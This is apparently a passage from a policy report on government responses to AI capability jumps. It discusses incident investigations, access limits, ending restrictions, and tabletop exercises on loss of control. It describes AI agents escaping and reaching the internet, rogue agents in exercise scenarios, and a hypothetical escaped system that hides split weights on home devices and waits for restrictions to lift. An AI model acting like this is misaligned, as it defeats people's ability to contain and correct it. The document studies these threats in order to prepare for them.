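| Who starts the investigation | OpenAI invited the outsiders | The NTSB, under federal law |
| Evidence | What OpenAI agreed to supply | Subpoenas, and a duty on operators to preserve wreckage and records |
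| Scope | Seven agreed questions | The probable cause and any related safety problem |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The NTSB decides, within legal limits on confidential material |
| Time | Four weeks from agreement to report | A preliminary report in about 30 days, and often one to two years for the final one |

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create something similar for AI. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, the federal body they propose could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open investigations only when clear triggers are met, limit them to the incident, and keep certain information confidential.

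Voluntary investigations have advantages. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood unredacted transcripts within days, while a company that receives a subpoena might respond through its lawyers. But outsiders who depend on invitations have to consider how their work will affect future ones. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

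Aviation law lets investigators get some cooperation from manufacturers without needing their invitation. Manufacturers may supply technical staff to an NTSB investigation, but not lawyers, and nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. An AI board could adopt both rules and, like the NTSB, publish in two stages. METR expects a full investigation of root causes to take weeks or months, and narrower inquiries to supply basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

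The NTSB publishes the causes of air crashes so that other companies can avoid them, but the cause of a capability jump might be a training method that other companies would want to copy. A board investigating a jump would probably have to publish what the model can do and how to defend against it, and keep the method in a secret annex. The law would also need to list jumps as grounds for an investigation, because a jump may happen without anything going wrong.

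### Who may use the new capability

While investigators work, other people will ask to use the model. Two releases in 2026 show how developers handled this without a government rule.

In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to selected organisations for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Some allied agencies gained access later, including Australia's in June.

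OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra in September, starting with a limited set of organisations but planning to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it would widen that access through a programme called Daybreak. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with the cyber safeguards switched off, so at least one allied government had seen what the model could do without them.

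Anthropic's approach is safer if the safeguards might fail, since outsiders cannot bypass a model's restrictions without access to it. OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit from abilities unrelated to hacking. For a jump in biology, where defenders gain less from the model and repairs take longer, a closed list of users would be a better starting point.

Both companies chose their own users. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that safety then depends on which chief executive is in charge. She is equally sceptical of a review by intelligence officials and technology companies, because it would not be independent. A government could partly answer this objection by publishing its criteria for choosing users, even if it kept the list of users secret.

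The criteria for access should start with who can repair the most flaws. A company that maintains an operating system can protect millions of customers with one update. A small water utility may have nobody able to use an advanced hacking model, so it needs the repairs much more than it needs access. Allied governments need enough access to test the model for themselves, or they will have to take the host's warnings on trust. Each user should have to keep logs, report flaws promptly and accept that the government can withdraw access.

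Restricted release leaves a large gap because it does not cover the developer. Keeping Mythos from the public did not stop Anthropic from using it. If a jump in capability sped up AI research, the company's own researchers would be the most consequential users, so an access list that covered only outsiders would not address the main danger.

### Deciding when restrictions end

An emergency order needs a test for when it should end. The possible tests below differ in which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

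| Test | Who has to prove what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Outside testers must find the risk acceptably low | Rare or hidden failures may not appear in tests |
| Safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use | The developer must persuade a reviewer | The developer chooses and presents much of the evidence |
| Fixed date | The government must make its case again to extend the order | The order may end while the danger remains |
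| Legislative vote | Whichever side needs a majority must win one | Members may vote for reasons unrelated to the model |

A clean test record can't rule out rare failures. Suppose testers give a model *n* realistic tasks and it never tries to escape. If it tries to escape on a fraction *p* of such tasks, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. A company that then ran 30,000 agents on similar tasks could still see up to about 300 escape attempts. To bring that down to about three, testers would need 30,000 clean runs, and the model would have to behave the same way whether or not it suspected a test.

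Testers can rarely do that much in a month, so someone has to decide under uncertainty. It makes sense for the government to bear the burden of proof at first, because it is interfering, and for the developer to bear it when it wants to restart the specific activity that caused the alarm. The developer has most of the evidence and would then have a reason to share it. But nobody can prove that a model will never do harm, so if the burden is vague, a two-week order could become a permanent ban. When officials issue the order, they should write down what evidence would be enough to restart the activity.

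The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how long an open-ended restriction can last. American regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes, and let it fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the software and regulators had approved new pilot training. The regulators refused to promise a return date, and Boeing stopped making the aircraft for several months in 2020, partly because it did not know when deliveries would resume. European regulators waited until January 2021 to let it fly, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. Allies and rivals might also end AI restrictions at different times, even if they have the same test results.

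OpenAI restarted its workloads one at a time after the Hugging Face break-in. Each had its own monitoring and limits on network access, and the company wrote clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. A government could restart work the same way, but it would want an outside reviewer, since another OpenAI model reached the internet within weeks of the restart.

Even confirming what had been shut down was difficult. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the model family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down. A stand-down should therefore begin with a list of every saved copy of the model and every job that uses one, checked by someone outside the team that compiled it.

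### When control is costly or impossible to regain

The hardest case is a model that has already escaped. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides such events by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The framework covers only potential catastrophes, so the Hugging Face break-in would fall well below its threshold.

If regaining control is extremely costly, a government first contains the system by cutting off what it runs on, such as data centres, networks or electricity. It then removes the threat, and only afterwards restores normal services. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring them too early undoes the containment. For example, a hostile system might split its weights across thousands of home devices and leave a small program monitoring the news. When the program found that the restrictions were ending, it would restart the system.

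When to reopen also depends on the cause. After an accidental loss of control, such as trading agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, it may be enough to break the connection, restart in a limited "safe mode" and check that the problem has gone. If a system is deliberately resisting people, Gruetzemacher would keep each measure in place until officials had verified that the threat was over.

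Some measures would themselves do enormous damage. Shutting down power across a country could interrupt food, water and medical care, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where the alternative was worse. Recovery planning has to cover harm from the response as well as from the AI system. Stores of food and medicine and backup power would help with both, and would make leaders more willing to act when they had to.

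If control is impossible to regain, there is no response or recovery to plan, so all the useful work comes beforehand. That work aims to make sure people can regain control, even if doing so causes heavy losses. Gruetzemacher's examples include robots that stop unless people regularly renew a cryptographic authorisation, and power stations with a physical shutdown that no hacker can override.

The distinction is useful, but the framework lacks a way for officials to verify that a threat has gone, which they would need to do before reopening anything. A dormant copy might never be detected, so waiting for certainty could keep networks closed indefinitely, and Gruetzemacher thinks few governments would accept the consequences. Officials would also have to distinguish an accident from deliberate resistance early on, and he concedes that the framework does not explain how.

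If nobody has lost control of the model after a jump, a government can still withdraw the new ability while the weights are in a few guarded data centres, but not once someone has published them or several competitors have caught up. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its Hugging Face agents soon. Restrictions on a single developer lose much of their purpose once equivalent models have spread, which is a reason to review the restrictions even if the original model is as dangerous as ever.

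### From emergency contact to lasting coordination

An emergency puts officials, developers and foreign governments in contact, and some people want to make that contact permanent. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI promised to match it.

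Embedded evaluators could solve much of the access problem that METR and Redwood faced, because they would already know the systems and the staff when something went wrong. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promised these evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that firms that do this work should have no other significant business with the developer. That seems a reasonable minimum, because an evaluator who finds a serious problem may have to recommend stopping the client's most valuable project.

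Employees also have to feel free to talk to the evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A law could protect such conversations much more convincingly than a company policy.

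The other parts of Amodei's proposal need government action, and the US administration has refused to slow AI development. President Trump supports outside auditors but praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". His position leaves room for sharing test results and investigating incidents, but very little for an agreed limit on the pace of research unless an emergency changes his mind.

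The most ambitious alternative is Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This openness would let every government see a jump coming and check that others were obeying the rules. The plan also relies on countries being able to destroy one another's compute if the agreement breaks down.

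Plan A would largely remove the problem of detecting a jump inside one company. It would also give every participant the methods behind the jump, so the agreement has to hold before the openness is safe. The group recommends the plan but does not expect governments to carry it out. The plan would be a poor basis for preparing for a jump in 2027, though some of its verification work could be useful to a smaller agreement.

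An administration that worries mainly about competition might be more persuaded by *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026). Jackson, writing for RAND, argues that a country which develops advanced AI second could still gain more from it if it has fewer and less damaging accidents. On this view, investigators and recovery plans help a country win. The argument works well if the benefits of AI build up over years, but less well if an intelligence explosion gives the first country a lead that nobody can close.

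Joint investigations might be the easiest form of lasting cooperation to start with. Under international aviation rules, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. A similar rule for AI would have given Australia the lead on the Medicare breach, with American experts and OpenAI's engineers assisting. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators travelled there to help, despite poor relations between the two governments. China had still not published its final findings three years later, so an AI agreement would need a deadline for publication as well as a right to take part.

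## What government exercises have shown

Governments can find some of the faults in their emergency plans before a real capability jump by running a table-top exercise, a simulation in which officials play their roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley describes the basic form, in which a facilitator presents a scenario to a roomful of people and talks them through the questions it raises. The facilitator may also add "injects", which are new events that complicate the situation and work best as surprises. When France's cybersecurity agency prepared an exercise for the Paris AI summit of 2025, it told facilitators not to share its *Situation Information file & guiding questions* with the players.

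### What an exercise can and cannot show

Exercises are good at exposing missing powers, missing information and confusion over roles. If nobody in the room knows who may order a data centre to shut down, the same gap would exist in a real emergency. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises simulating a flu pandemic that started in China. The draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge. Covid reached the United States about three months later, before anyone had fixed most of the problems.

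The designers of an exercise choose its scenario, so the exercise can't show how likely that scenario is. It is also weak evidence of how officials would act under real stress, because the players know that nobody will die and that they can go home at the end. Some exercises produce very little of use. Brian Donohue, a security researcher whom Hurley interviewed, says organisers end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" if they have no clear aim.

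Discussing a measure doesn't test whether it works. Every year, NATO's cyber defence centre runs an exercise in which teams defend thousands of systems against attackers in real time. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) calls it the largest "live-fire" exercise of its kind. The closest equivalent for a capability jump would be a timed shutdown drill at an AI developer.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" series

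The largest set of AI exercises comes from RAND, whose "Day After AGI" games are about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In most of the American games, 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players receive a briefing, discuss what it means and recommend a course of action. In a second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse. The game takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

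The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology have otherwise changed little. Notetakers record which questions the discussion depended on, and which capabilities and plans ("playbooks") the players wanted. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 games across nine scenarios in the first year or so and described the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

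### An attack that nobody could trace

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games, begun in spring 2025, that used a RAND scenario. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate with people.

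Players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response to discourage further moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. The United States would struggle to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

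Players in the game learned who the attacker was after a week, which turned out to be fairly realistic. OpenAI needed nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, even with the agents' records. A government without those records would probably take longer, so its first decisions would have to make sense whoever the attacker was. Players identified several such steps, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

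The players were much less sure how to carry out a shutdown. In all four games, they wanted to switch off infected systems but doubted that the government could do it. They had no list of the infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. They also didn't know how much harm a shutdown would do. Their ideas for attacking the rogue agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

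In two games, players argued about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, as a kind of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could destroy equipment the country needed to recover. The players did not reach agreement in either game.

Players in one game pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials couldn't trust the lines they would use to organise a response. The game didn't test this problem, because the players could still talk freely to each other. A future game could test it by putting the players in separate rooms and cutting off their telephones halfway through.

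All four groups also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, much like the incident channel the two governments have since promised.

### A breakthrough without an attack

Of the exercises described here, only RAND's Two Moonshots clearly tested a capability jump in which nothing had gone wrong. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six games. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers general intelligence, and asks the government for support.

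Players first had to decide whether to believe the company. They had no quick way to check its claim or to judge whether being first would give the United States a lasting advantage. How much time they thought they had depended partly on how they interpreted "general intelligence". Those who believed in a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

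The groups also disagreed about policy. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about safety would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and they discussed giving AI companies access to classified data. A real government might therefore respond to a jump in capability by speeding up AI development, a possibility that the plans for pauses and restrictions mostly do not cover.

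The order of events may have encouraged this. Players heard about a Chinese programme before they heard about the American breakthrough, so many of them were probably already thinking about a race. RAND could test this by running only the second turn with some groups.

Two Moonshots also did not test detection, because the company came forward for help. A company that preferred secrecy could probably have kept quiet without breaking American reporting laws.

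### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The best recent evidence on European governments comes from three exercises developed jointly by RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the sessions, each held in a different country with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers.

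In one exercise, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. To restrict the model, the government would have had to admit a failure of oversight and damage a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. The government could put pressure on the first developer, but it had no similar way to control copies of the second model.

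Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one or an ordinary operational problem. They also depended on the developer's own assessment of its model. Because they didn't know how exposed their infrastructure was, they couldn't decide what to protect first. Their proposals included restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on critical systems to find weak points.

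The officials wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance, the ability to test models independently, regular reviews of national cyber defences, and international arrangements that could start quickly. They saw public funding and government purchasing as ways to make developers share more information. They found that specific instructions for the organisations most at risk were more useful than general warnings or silence. They debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted partners or more widely, possibly even with adversaries.

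Shamir and colleagues' summary combines the results of the three sessions without comparing the countries. A comparison would be valuable because the countries' positions differ. France has a prominent domestic developer, Mistral, and could easily face the FlowGPT dilemma. The Dutch government would more likely be dealing with a foreign company that it had never funded and could do little to influence.

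### Other scenarios and other governments

RAND has also run a biological scenario in ten exercises with 119 participants, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic, and states and other groups then raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against natural diseases too.

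RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about a Chinese campaign that exploited American anger over AI and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to separate genuine protest from foreign influence in time to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without a clear way to contact federal agencies.

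NATO held a broader exercise in June 2026 at JATEC, a centre for sharing lessons from the war in Ukraine. In the scenario, a cyberattack by an authoritarian neighbour cut off electricity in the fictional country of Perantsa, and participants also dealt with floods and an attack on the banks. Ukrainian officials played the attackers. According to natoaktual.cz's Czech summary of a Financial Times report, the attackers spread AI-written messages that accused the government of incompetence and offered help to the victims. The defenders appealed for unity and warned about people who spread chaos. Experts said such simulations improve cooperation between civilian agencies and the military but can't fully reproduce a real war.

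On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played the US government in a game about a crisis over Taiwan in 2027, and an AI agent played the Chinese government. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the game in *Red Kraken*. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations.

Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and needed three more tokens than the other side to win a target. The legislators spread their defences widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days, then moved to commercial software the legislators had left exposed. CSIS concluded that a trained agent can imitate Beijing effectively, but one game against American players is too little evidence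 for that. The limit on tokens is an improvement over most table-top exercises, because it forced players to leave something undefended.

The US Army's exercise of April 2026 had a narrower purpose, and was closer to a consultation with suppliers than a test of an emergency plan. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, the Army's own account on EIN Presswire, describes a half-day session with 14 executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the scenario, an adversary was using AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond, and the executives had to identify existing AI products that could help. One general left with 19 points to work on.

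In June 2024, US federal officials and companies simulated a cyberattack on an important AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) calls it the first joint exercise of its kind. Commenting on a US cyber agency exercise of this type, Lucas noted in *Thoughts* that a company may have to share information in a group that includes its customers, competitors and suppliers. A company in that position might reasonably say very little. In spring 2025, the Canadian office that supports the prime minister and cabinet held a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately.

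### What AI companies are rehearsing

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of the report, describes the most likely scenario as a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The cause could be a group of agents that escapes from a test or a criminal who misuses a public model.

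OpenAI confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson said its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which the company does not consider inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Its safety policy included incident readiness exercises in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), but the company rewrote the policy three months later.

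The other details come from people Axios did not name. Many of them expected a major incident within 6 to 12 months. As Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* points out, the planning doesn't prove that one is coming. Much of the work reportedly concerns the political aftermath, especially how to educate members of Congress before they write new laws. That is useful to the companies, but unlike a joint exercise with the government, it wouldn't show whether OpenAI could reach the right official at three in the morning.

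### Gaps that recur

| Exercise | Number of sessions | What started the crisis | Capability jump without an attack or damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Deadly cyberattack of unknown origin | No |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Chinese AI programme, then an American company's claim | Yes, but the company announced it |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Accidental release of an AI-generated virus | No |
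| Societal Warfare | 7 | Chinese influence campaign | No |
| Germany, Netherlands, France | 3 | Criminal misuse of a state-backed model | No |
| JATEC | 1 | Cyberattack on the power grid | No |
| Red Kraken | 1 | Crisis over Taiwan | No |
| US Army, April 2026 | 1 | AI-driven attack on Army networks | No |

The most consistent finding is that governments can't judge an advanced model without its developer's help. This came up after the rogue-agent attack, the American company's claim and the criminal misuse of FlowGPT. These scenarios have little else in common, so the lack of expertise in government is probably real. Players in Robot Insurgency weren't sure whether to build that expertise inside government or borrow it from AI companies, which employ most of the specialists. Borrowing would be faster, but a company may have a stake in how a model is judged.

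Players also repeatedly lacked a working arrangement with the AI companies. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time. Companies do most of the research, and most of the effects lie outside direct state control. Players often lacked foreign contacts too, and found that international cooperation was too slow to arrange once a crisis had begun.

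Other findings depend heavily on the scenario. The main problem in Robot Insurgency was identifying the attacker, because the designers had hidden who it was. Players wanted disease surveillance in the game about a virus and backup systems in the game about infrastructure. China could be an enemy, a competitor or a necessary partner, sometimes in the same game. A government that planned from only one of these exercises would be well prepared for that event but might be poorly prepared for a different one.

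### How much weight the results deserve

Four games is a small sample. If a problem would arise in 30% of all possible groups of players, the chance that four games would miss it is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The failure of communications came up in only one Robot Insurgency game and could easily have come up in none. Even a point that all four groups raised might arise in only about half of all groups, since the chance of four in a row would still be 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

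Many of the players were not officials. In Robot Insurgency, analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places, and one group of 12 had only one current or former government employee. The Societal Warfare games included law students. Analysts can't show how a cabinet would behave, even though they may know more about AI than a cabinet secretary does. The three European exercises are stronger in this respect because the players were senior officials.

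Some sponsors have a view of the risks of AI. RAND's funding for Robot Insurgency included gifts from Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. They are more likely to influence which subjects get enough money for a series of games. CSIS ended its account of Red Kraken by recommending that Congress fund more games with AI agents and work with think tanks like CSIS.

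The scenarios are also designed to produce a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* summarises 26 games and explains that each Infinite Potential game presents a future in which AI has outpaced governance. Such games can't show that governance will fall behind, because they assume it has. They are better evidence about what officials would need if that happened.

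RAND's notetakers record the capabilities players ask for and use their judgement to add others that the discussion implies. Players can ask for as many as they like because they have no budget. The resulting list gives a government little idea of what to buy first.

Experiments could answer some of these objections. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames, which produce evidence about how people behave. RAND plans similar experiments with Robot Insurgency. It may give some future groups the means to trace the attack quickly, to see whether this changes their decisions.

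The same method would suit a quiet capability jump. Players would receive one ambiguous report that a developer's research had doubled in speed, with no victims and no request for help. The alarm would be false in about three out of four games, as in the earlier illustration. Someone from an AI company would play the developer and answer only the questions the law required. Half the groups would have a written severity scale, and researchers would compare how long each group took to act and how much harm its orders did when the alarm was false. In a final turn, researchers could ask players to end the emergency, which would test whether they had decided beforehand what evidence would be enough to do so.
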